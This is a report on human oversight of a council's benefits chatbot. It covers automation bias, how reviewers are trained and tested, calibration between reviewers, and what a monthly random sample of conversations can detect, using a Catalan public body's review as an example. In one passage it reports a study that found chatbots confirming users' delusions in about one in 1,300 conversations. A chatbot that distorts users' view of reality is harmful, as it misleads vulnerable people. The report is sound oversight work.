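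Software that highlights one problem can make reviewers miss another. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 99 professional airport screeners with a simulated aid that put a red frame around possible explosives (*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*). The screeners missed more knives when the frame marked something harmless elsewhere in the same bag. In conversation review, a highlighted swear word might distract the reviewer from a wrong deadline three messages later.

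### Rare faults

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where participants look for a target, such as a weapon, among other objects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues with the first experiments on the effect in visual cognition, and reports that later studies found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

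Untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains a target, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Real targets are often much rarer, appearing in well below 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

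*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely see a target may demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they may stop searching too soon. Mind wandering probably contributes too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the images contained a target, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The effects of rarity and poor attention therefore partly overlap.

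The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. A council that tells its reviewers to slow down or work in pairs may therefore not solve the problem.

### From images to conversations

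These experiments used pictures rather than transcripts. An airport screener knows what a knife looks like, but someone reviewing a transcript may be looking for a wrong date, a missing warning or a hint of homelessness, and often cannot recognise the fault without looking up a rule. Participants in the emissions experiment missed most of the rule errors even though more than half of the figures they saw were wrong, so people can miss difficult faults even when those faults are not rare.

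*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older experiments on sustained attention used signals that appeared briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A past conversation also stays on the screen, so its reviewer can go back and check it. An operator watching live conversations has less opportunity to do this, which makes the task more like those in the older experiments.

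Both proposed causes of the effect could plausibly apply to text. After 300 sound conversations, a reviewer may give a doubtful answer the benefit of the doubt, or stop reading a long transcript once the first half looks normal. Anthropic's experiment used text but did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so it can't separate rarity from the other causes of misses. Reviewers probably miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer, but the percentages from image searches can't be used to estimate how large that share is for text.

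### Experts doing their own work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little knowledge of the task and little reason to care about it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. These counts are approximate because one study appears twice and the survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

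Five of the studies that found the bias recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on work unlike their own. The remaining three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts tasks that suited their jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche infer that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI's advice.

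Knowledge may explain the difference better than incentives, since a bonus had no effect in the emissions experiment and the advanced residents earned nothing extra for resisting wrong estimates. Counting studies also leaves out their size and quality, and a small study can easily fail to detect a real bias. The mammography experiment is a strong counterexample, because experienced radiologists still followed much of the wrong advice.

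The council can expect a senior benefits officer to catch more errors than a temporary worker with a checklist, particularly errors about the rules, but it can't assume she will catch nearly all of them.

### Explanations as a remedy

One proposed remedy is for the AI to explain its answers so that people can spot faulty reasoning, but the results are mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the researchers warn that studies with explanations may differ in other ways. A larger average gain also does not show that people caught more of the AI's errors.

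Explanations can even make people trust an AI more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, cites earlier research on people in which explanations increased over-reliance in some experiments, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations produced afterwards, and may sound convincing without reflecting how the system reached its answer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI's advice shifted people's choices even though the screen showed how it graded each applicant's gender and nationality.

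An explanation is therefore most useful when it makes the answer quick to check. The council's chatbot could show the passage from the benefits rules that its answer relies on, with the date and a link to the full page. If it wrote a paragraph defending its answer instead, the reviewer would have more to read and nothing to check the answer against. Reviewers also need to know which source is current, because a wrong answer can match a passage quoted from an old leaflet.

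Another approach is to withhold the AI's advice when the AI is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but that clinicians then missed more of the cases they should have caught.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The other remedy is to have people form a view before they see the AI's suggestion, and the evidence for it is more encouraging. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which showing people a recommendation first increased their reliance on the AI, while having them form their own hypothesis first led to more appropriate use and more accurate decisions. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that forming a view first reduces over-reliance.

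But a first judgement is of little use if the reviewer is guessing. In the other study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions outside their expertise and estimated the probability of each answer before consulting GPT-4, which was right about 75% of the time. Everyone made an estimate first, so the study can't show whether doing so helped. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but no more accurate overall.

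Committing to an answer first could also make experts stubborn. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct AI alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed. When the reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer should therefore recheck the evidence and not automatically favor either answer.

The council could try this with the 700 conversations a month about appeal deadlines. The adviser would see the date of the decision letter, work out the deadline and enter it before the chatbot's draft appeared. If the two deadlines differed, she would have to open the rule before sending anything. If each conversation took an extra two minutes, to use an illustrative figure, this would add about 23 hours of work a month. The method would be too slow for all 40,000 conversations, and it doesn't suit open questions with many acceptable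 answers. A quicker version for past conversations is to hide any risk score or flag until the reviewer has recorded her own verdict.

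## Training and qualifying operators

Organisations that use high-risk AI systems in the EU will soon have to assign oversight to people with suitable training. A general course on AI literacy is the easiest training to provide and may be useful, but it does not make people reliable at catching an AI's mistakes. Such a course explains how language models work, how to phrase requests and why answers need checking.

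### What a 20-hour course left undone

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including lessons on evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning.

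| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The differences in the last column are larger than simple subtraction would give because the researchers adjusted the comparison statistically.

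About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The averages therefore include physicians who never saw the wrong advice and three cases in which the advice was sound. Wrong recommendations probably affected the physicians who read them more than the table suggests. However, the test was severe because the advice contained errors in half the cases, and no real patient depended on the answers.

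Everyone in the trial had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they also receive AI-literacy training. Both findings could be true if training helps people use good advice but leaves them vulnerable to bad advice. For the council, a certificate from a general course is weak evidence that an adviser will notice a wrong appeal deadline.

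### Warnings beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up trial of a "nudge", a change in presentation that steers people without limiting their choices. The 72 participants were also physicians with AI training. The trial's entry on DecenTrialz, a site that lists clinical trials, set a minimum of ten hours of training. The physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors in both groups.

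The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. Beside each case, they saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, both based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

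The true benefit could therefore be slight or substantial. Because the physicians saw both additions together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it showed them which cases to doubt, while the benchmark score was the same for every case. If so, the physicians benefited from a second opinion and may not have become better at finding errors themselves.

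The second opinion can also be wrong. For example, three models could all rely on the same outdated benefits rule and give a wrong answer a green light. The council could use such a signal alongside training, but its advisers would need practice with cases where a wrong answer gets a green light.

### Learning from failures

Another approach is to let trainees experience the system's failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with the help of an automated aid. The aid's main functions were to raise an alarm when something broke, diagnose the fault and recommend a repair.

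The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training. These students recorded every fault they noticed and received feedback on how many they had found.

In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned about such failures, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced them in training. When the aid later failed to report another fault, 22.2% of the warned group and 18.2% of the other group missed it. The warned group had apparently learned from the first failure what the others had learned in training. The groups were so small that 18.2% represents two people.

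If an adviser at the council approves a wrong answer, the user may never complain, and she may never learn that it was wrong. In training, she can see this kind of failure before it affects anyone.

The experience did not help students with the aid's other function, diagnosis. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In a companion experiment, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function.

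A larger experiment from the same Berlin university gives better evidence that such experience helps people reject wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid. Half saw it give a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen it fail before.

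The students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but those who had seen it fail continued to check almost everything. Even so, five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it. When asked, four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A record that an adviser opened the right page therefore does not prove that she took in what it said.

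### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey co-wrote the review and both experiments, so the apparent contradiction is not simply a disagreement between rival laboratories.

Part of the conflict disappears if "prevented" means "eliminated", because failure training reduced errors in both experiments but some students still made them. The kind of training also matters. All the students had been warned to check the aid, but the warning alone left many of them vulnerable, and experiencing a failure reduced errors further.

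Most students in the 2008 experiment followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, but only one in eight did so on a similar task in 2010. The 2010 students first had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid, which may have made them better at checking it. But the aid and the procedure also differed, so the test's effect is unknown.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how long the training's effect lasts. In the 2010 experiment, the two wrong diagnoses came no more than about two hours apart. An adviser who completes the training in March may still be approving drafts in November, after seeing hundreds of correct ones. The evidence supports using failure training to reduce errors, but it gives no reason to treat a trained operator as a reliable safeguard.

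### A proposed curriculum for the council

Training also has to cover the particular system and the job. The EDPS describes a tool used in the Basque Country that estimates the risk of serious violence by a partner. Police officers and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions.

The EDPS recommends that training cover how the system works and where it fails, examples of real failures, the operator's procedures and tools, the purpose of the human task, and criteria for decisions that require discretion. The proposed curriculum below applies that list to the council's benefits chatbot. The hours are estimates that the council should revise after the first course.

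| Module | Hours | Content | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| System limits | 2 | Which documents the chatbot uses; what its alerts can miss | Predict which of 20 questions it will answer wrongly, then see its answers |
| Real failure cases | 6 | Missed alerts, wrong drafts, outdated sources and misleading handover summaries | Approve or correct 40 drafts, with feedback after each one |
| Actions and tools | 4 | Taking over, correcting answers, blocking topics, suspending the service and recording decisions | Practise on a test copy of the service, including a shift when the alert queue breaks down |
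| Error costs | 1 | What a missed fault or an unnecessary correction does to a user | Assign 15 mistakes to the four escalation levels, then compare with the subject expert |
| Judgement calls | 3 | Written criteria for incomplete, unclear or poorly worded answers | Grade 20 borderline answers alone, then discuss them |

The 16-hour course is meant for trainees who are already benefits advisers. A new employee should first learn to answer benefits questions without the chatbot, just as the Berlin students learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid. Otherwise she will have nothing to compare the chatbot's drafts with. Reviewers can take the same course, but should spend some of the time allotted to live takeovers on finding patterns across conversations.

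The module on failures is the longest because it has the best experimental support. The council can take cases for it from complaints and its fault register. Before launch it will have neither, so the maintainer and subject expert will need to question the chatbot until they find enough mistakes. The cases should include wrong answers that are well written and sound confident. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, although no study in that review tested this directly.

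Operators need immediate feedback during training. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question and within a few rounds adjusted how much they relied on a language model. The paper points out that users rarely get such clear and prompt feedback in everyday life. Months of approving drafts are therefore no substitute for training the council's advisers, who may repeat the same mistake without finding out.

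For half of the 40 drafts, trainees should write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes an exercise in which 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and rated its influence on their reasoning. The council's trainer could use the same method to see which of an adviser's answers the chatbot improved and which it made worse.

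To make sure trainees take in what they read, the trainer can occasionally hide the screen after a trainee approves a draft and ask for the date of the decision letter and the rule that sets the deadline. A trainee who opened both documents but can't answer needs to slow down or check in a different way.

In the module on the consequences of errors, operators learn which mistakes matter most. The EDPS contrasts banking, where a false fraud alert blocks a legitimate payment, with breast screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal. At the council, holding back a sound draft about an appeal usually delays the user by a few hours, while sending a wrong deadline can lose them the appeal. But an adviser who changes a correct "you qualify" to "you do not qualify" does just as much harm as a chatbot that makes the same mistake.

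### A pass test

The council should also set a test, because attending training does not show that someone can do the job. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), such a test must measure whether people catch AI errors and leave correct output alone. Operators must also be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a count of corrections would be misleading. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They were wrong to do so in about two-thirds of those cases, and they still accepted about 60% of the AI's wrong recommendations.

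The council's test could have three parts. The numbers are again a proposal.

1. **Drafts.** The trainee handles 40 new drafts, of which 12 contain a fault. To pass, she must catch at least ten faults and wrongly reject or change the substance of no more than three of the 28 sound drafts. At the usual six minutes each, this takes four hours, with breaks.
2. **Live conversations.** Actors play six users. Three need an adviser urgently, and one of these three sets off no alert. The trainee must take over all three within five minutes of the first sign of danger, correct anything harmful that the chatbot has said, and hand each conversation back properly.
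3. **Authority.** The trainee reads ten short cases and states who decides. She must know, for example, that she can suspend the chatbot without permission but can't restart it, even if a message on the screen tells her that it is safe to do so.

A trainee who approved every draft would get 28 of the 40 right and score 70%, but would miss all 12 faulty ones. A trainee who rejected every draft would catch all 12 but delay 28 sound answers. Both trainees fail when the test sets separate limits for approving faulty drafts and rejecting sound ones.

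The subject expert should prepare the test answers and remove any draft on which qualified colleagues disagree. The independent checker can then confirm the results, because the owner may be tempted to pass people to fill the rota. A trainee who fails should practise spotting the kinds of fault she missed and retake the test with new cases. Until she passes, a qualified adviser must check her drafts before they go out.

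Luck still affects the result. For example, a trainee who catches 70% of such faults on average would have about a one in four chance of catching at least ten out of 12, while one who catches 90% would fall short about one time in nine. More drafts would make the result more reliable but the test longer.

The test also contains far more faults than an ordinary working day, and the trainee knows that someone is watching. It can show that she recognises a wrong deadline, but not that she will still be alert after 200 sound drafts. The council will need to keep testing her at work to find that out.

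### Calibration between reviewers

Two qualified reviewers can still disagree about what counts as a fault. Suppose the chatbot tells a user, "You usually have one month to appeal," but doesn't mention that the council sometimes accepts late appeals. One marks the answer as correct, while the other reports a serious omission. If they read different conversations, the council's fault rate will depend partly on who reviews which ones.

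In calibration, reviewers judge the same conversations and then resolve their differences. The EDPS recommends criteria for tasks that have no single clear answer. It also describes a form of double-checking in which two people judge a case without knowing each other's decision, so that the second does not follow the first.

The rate of agreement between reviewers can be misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 conversations and each marks six as faulty, but only two conversations appear on both lists. They agree that 90 are sound and two are faulty, so their agreement rate is 92%, even though they agree on only two of the ten conversations that at least one of them marked.

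Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this problem, allows for agreement by chance. If each reviewer marked 6% of conversations at random, they would agree on 88.7% of them anyway. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

(0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The council should also report the number of shared and separate flags, since these are easier to understand and show where to start the discussion.

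Each month, the reviewers could independently judge the same 20 conversations, chosen to include difficult ones. They would then discuss their differences for an hour, and the subject expert would settle any that remained. If the expert decides that an answer about appeals must mention late applications, that ruling should go into the written criteria with the conversation as an example. Recent verdicts on similar answers may then need correcting.

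Two reviewers can agree and still be wrong if both learned the same outdated rule. The monthly set should therefore include several conversations whose answers the expert has checked against current law. Reviewers should also remain free to disagree with the criteria, since a new kind of fault may not fit any of them.

### Refreshers after changes

A new version of the model may remove familiar faults and introduce others. The Berlin experiments suggest that experience with one kind of failure does little to help people catch another, so an adviser who has learned to check for old leaflets may miss a new tendency to confuse two similar benefits. She may also waste time checking for a fault that the maintainer has fixed.

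Before an update goes live, the maintainer should run the training cases and some new questions through the new version. Operators and reviewers then need a short session on what has changed, with perhaps ten drafts that contain the new faults. The same applies when benefits rules change, when the chatbot gains a new function, or when a review discovers an unfamiliar kind of mistake. If an outside company supplies the model, the council's contract should require notice of updates, because otherwise the chatbot may change before anyone has retrained the staff.

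Staff also need refreshers even when nothing has changed. The experiments do not show how often they need them, so any fixed interval is a guess. The council could start with a two-hour session every six months and shorten the interval if its checks at work show that staff are missing more faults. The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", brief questions or simulated problems during normal work that make operators look closely at the system again.

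### Loss of skill

An adviser who only approves drafts may gradually lose the ability to write them. Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in industrial control rooms. When an operator has to take over from an automatic system, something has probably gone wrong, and fixing it may require unusual actions. Bainbridge argued that the operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, although automation may have removed the routine practice that maintains skill.

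The EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, attributing the pilots' inability to respond to system failures partly to their poor understanding of the automated systems and their reliance on them. The crash illustrates the danger, but a single accident cannot show how quickly people lose a skill.

The evidence on language models is still limited. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model as an answer engine may become worse at reasoning on their own. Many of the warnings it cites come from opinion papers and surveys. It also describes experimental evidence that structured support from a model can improve diagnosis in the short term, though the model's convenience may encourage too much trust.

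The council can guard against the risk by having advisers answer some questions without a draft, which would take fairly little time. If they did this for 5% of the 2,700 conversations that need approval each month, and each took an extra six minutes, the 135 conversations would add about 13.5 hours of work a month. Software should choose the conversations at random, so that advisers don't keep only the easy ones. The council could also compare these answers with the chatbot's unused drafts to see whether its advisers still know the rules.

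Advisers also need to practise handling emergencies, because some may go weeks without one. A short drill every three months would let each adviser practise taking over, calling for help and staying with a frightened user.

### Support for staff who read distressing conversations

Some of this material is distressing to read. The EDPS describes how social media companies outsource content moderation to firms whose workers view graphic violence and child abuse material, often without mental health support and sometimes with only seconds to judge each item. It warns that these conditions harm the workers and make their moderation less effective.

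The council's staff will usually see less extreme material, but an adviser may spend an hour with someone threatening suicide and never learn what happened to them. Reviewers may read several such conversations in a row, knowing it is too late to intervene.

Candidates should know before they accept the role that it may involve reading distressing conversations, and should be able to decline or leave it without harming their careers. The rota should spread these conversations among several people and allow time away from the queue after a difficult one. Staff also need confidential counselling during working hours, and a supervisor who will talk through a case with them without treating it as a performance review. These are sensible precautions, but the EDPS does not compare kinds of support, so the council should ask its staff which ones help.

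Measures to protect staff can conflict with measures to reduce bias. If the software hides its risk score until a reviewer has reached her own verdict, she may open a description of child abuse without warning. The council can resolve this by labelling the subject of the conversation, for example "Mentions violence at home", while hiding any assessment of the chatbot's answer.

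## What a monthly random sample of conversations can and cannot show

Many organisations check a chatbot by reading a random sample of its conversations each month. A sample of 150 gives a fair estimate of how often the chatbot makes common errors, but it will usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations.

### The review at a Catalan public body

AOC, the Open Administration of Catalonia, runs digital services such as electronic identification, official notifications and invoicing. Its generative AI chatbots have answered questions about these services since May 2024. They now cover six of the services and average 11,575 users a month. AOC classes them as limited-risk systems under the AI Act, and nobody checks an answer before the user sees it. Every week, experts read the logs, write correct answers to the questions the chatbots got wrong, and adjust the chatbots'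 instructions. Every month, staff also evaluate 150 randomly selected conversations and others they already know contain errors. AOC publishes a success rate of 91.33% and dates its last review 15 June 2026.

AOC's *Best practices guide for implementing a chatbot with generative AI* describes a monthly sample in which staff take five conversations from each of 30 days, one each from the morning, midday, afternoon, evening and night. They mark each conversation yes or no for whether the bot correctly solved the citizen's problem. A single wrong reply makes the whole conversation a failure. Review and correction together take about an hour a day.

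A rate of 91.33% equals 137 successes out of 150. AOC reported those numbers for the sample from 15 March to 14 April 2025 and said that they matched the rate for January. For June 2026 it gives only the percentage, so we can only infer that this figure also comes from a single sample of 150. The figure may also be an old one. If the true success rate were 91.33%, a new sample of 150 would contain exactly 137 successes only about 12% of the time. This and the other calculations below are illustrations. An old figure would matter because the chatbots have changed. AOC describes them on another page as using GPT-4o, while the current description lists GPT 5.4 mini.

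The yes-or-no question also doesn't record how serious each failure was. Leaving out a useful link counts the same as telling someone the wrong way to open an official notification, which could make them miss a deadline. The rate could stay at 91% while the failures became more serious.

The success rate also depends on which conversations it includes. In the spring 2025 review, 36% of the queries, or about 54 of the 150 conversations, were about matters outside AOC's services, where the right response is to say so and direct the user elsewhere. If all 13 failures were among the other 96, the chatbots succeeded in only 86% of the conversations about AOC's own services. AOC does not publish how many failures fell in each group.

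### The margin of error around 91.33%

Suppose a chatbot succeeds in a share p of its conversations, and reviewers choose n of them independently and judge each one correctly. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the score of a single conversation has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n scores has a variance n times smaller. Its square root, the standard error, measures how far a sample result typically falls from the true rate:

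√(p(1 − p) / n)

For AOC's sample, the standard error is √(0.9133 × 0.0867 / 150) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The simplest 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, therefore extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample's rate, from 86.8% to 95.8%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using the central limit theorem to calculate confidence intervals for samples smaller than a few hundred. In its simulations with samples of 100, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails completely when a sample contains no failures, because the standard error is then zero and the result looks certain.

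They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which tests every possible true rate p to see whether the observed result would be unsurprising:

|0.9133 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 150)

The rates that satisfy this condition range from 85.7% to 94.9%, so AOC's chatbots may fail in anywhere from one in 20 conversations to one in seven.

The total number of conversations makes almost no difference to this margin. A sample of 150 from the council's 40,000 monthly conversations would be about as precise as 150 from a service with 10,000. Sampling targets set as percentages can therefore mislead. A 10% sample of the council's conversations would be 4,000, enough for a precise estimate, but a 10% sample from a service with 500 conversations would be only 50.

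If reviewers read 150 conversations from one afternoon, a temporary fault that day could distort the result, and the formula would understate the uncertainty. AOC avoids this by spreading its sample across the month. But it takes the same number from each part of the day, so a conversation at night is more likely to be sampled than one at a busier time.

Suppose that 5% of conversations happen at night, and that the chatbot succeeds in 80% of those and 93% of the rest. The true success rate is 92.4%, but a sample that takes one-fifth of its conversations from the night would average 90.4%. AOC could correct this bias by weighting each part of the day by its share of the traffic. It reports that performance stays constant through the day, in which case the bias would be small.

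### The chance of seeing a rare failure

A serious failure may be much less common than an ordinary wrong answer. If it occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that one randomly chosen conversation does not contain it is 1 − p. The chance that none of n conversations contains it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance, set this equal to 0.95 and solve for n:

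n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to the council's chatbot.

| How often the failure occurs | Cases among 40,000 conversations | Chance that a sample of 150 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 78% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 14% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1.5% | 29,956 |

If 40 people a month receive a dangerous answer, the council's reviewers will most likely see none of those answers. Reading 2,995 conversations a month would give the reviewers a good chance, but no guarantee, of finding one, and would take about 100 hours at two minutes per conversation.

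A sample without failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a month's sample of 150 conversations contained no dangerous answers, the council could reasonably say that the true rate is probably below about 2%, but 2% of 40,000 conversations is 800. The 2% limit is the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^150 = 0.05. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation.

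Failures this rare occur in real services. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week on Anthropic's Claude. In about one in 1,300 (0.076%), they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. A sample of 150 would contain no such conversation about nine times out of ten.

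The frequency also depended heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of potential harm to users' beliefs, value judgements and actions. At least one was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. The council therefore can't take its base rate (the share of all conversations with a given failure) from a chatbot that people use for other things.

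### Mistakes by the reviewers

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If their sensitivity, the share of these failures they catch, is 70%, they are less likely to detect a rare problem. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, their chance of finding at least one case in a sample of 150 drops from 14% to 10%.

Reviewers can also mark sound conversations as failures. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the social media company Pinterest handles both kinds of mistake. If r is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate, the share of sound items wrongly marked, then:

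measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

When failures are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the measured failure rate. Suppose the council's chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, and its reviewers catch 70% of these but wrongly flag 1% of the sound conversations. The measured rate would average 1.07%, more than ten times the true rate, and over 90% of the flagged conversations would be sound. A second check of every flagged conversation would remove many of these false positives, but it would not recover the failures the first reviewer missed.

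An organisation that knows its reviewers' error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

AOC measured a failure rate of 8.67% in spring 2025. If its reviewers had caught 70% of failures and marked no sound conversations as failures, the estimated true failure rate would be 12.4%, and the success rate would be 87.6% instead of 91.33%. Outsiders can't make this correction because AOC does not publish its reviewers' error rates. The confidence interval doesn't account for reviewer error either, because it reflects only random variation in which conversations were sampled.

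Reviewing more conversations does not correct mistakes of this kind. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, inconsistent judgements and changes in the mix of topics often explain more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does. In those cases, they improve the labelling instructions and have people check selected items.

### Delay

If conversations are spread evenly over a 30-day month and reviewers read the sample on the last day, the average conversation is 15 days old by then. A user who was told on the 2nd that he had three months to appeal, when the limit was one month, may have a day or two left when a reviewer opens the conversation.

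Reviewing weekly would cut the average wait to three or four days, so AOC's weekly log reviews may limit the damage from common errors better than its monthly evaluation does.

A rare failure takes much longer to enter the sample than to be reviewed once it is there. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 14% chance of appearing in a monthly sample of 150, so it takes about seven months on average to appear. At the council, nearly 290 people would have received the bad answer by then.

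AOC deletes conversations after three months and masks telephone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers before it stores the messages. These are sensible privacy measures, but they mean that staff who discover an old fault often cannot trace the people it affected. The council promises to contact users after a moderate or serious error, so it has to decide how long to keep conversations and contact details, and tell users that it keeps them.

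### Noticing that the service has got worse

Small samples often make comparisons between monthly rates meaningless. The project page that mentions GPT-4o gives a success rate of 88%. If that figure also came from 150 conversations, it represents 132 successes, five fewer than the 137 in the newer sample. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard error of the difference between two independent samples as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which here is 3.5 percentage points. The change could be anything from a decline of 3.5 points to an improvement of 10, so the two figures do not show that the chatbots improved.

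The same problem can hide a real decline. Suppose a faulty update reduces the true success rate of the council's chatbot from 91% to 85%, and staff compare the samples from before and after. The standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the measured rates must differ by at least 7.3 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. The real decline is only six points, so the council would have about a one in three chance of detecting it, even though 2,400 more conversations a month would be going wrong.

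To raise that chance to 80%, the council would need to sample about 460 conversations in each month. It could instead compare the combined samples from the three months before the update with those from the three months after, but the updated chatbot would then run for three months before anyone had the answer. A council that knows when it changed the chatbot would do better to read extra conversations in the days after the change.

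### Small groups of users

A sample that is large enough for the whole service may contain very few conversations of the kind that matter most. This is how 150 random conversations would divide, on average, among the kinds of question that the council's chatbot receives:

| Kind of question | Conversations a month | Average number in a sample of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, forms and addresses | 26,000 | 97.5 |
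| General rules on benefits | 11,200 | 42 |
| Whether this user qualifies | 2,000 | 7.5 |
| The appeal deadline in this user's case | 700 | 2.6 |
| Homelessness tonight, violence at home or thoughts of suicide | 100 | 0.4 |

About two-thirds of the monthly samples would contain no emergency. The reviewers could report a 95% success rate every month for a year without learning whether the chatbot recognises someone who has nowhere to sleep. Nearly two-thirds of their reading would be about opening hours, forms and addresses.

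AOC's chatbots work in Catalan and Spanish. If they did worse in one language, the combined rate could hide that too. AOC notes that Catalan is not one of the main languages used to train the underlying model.

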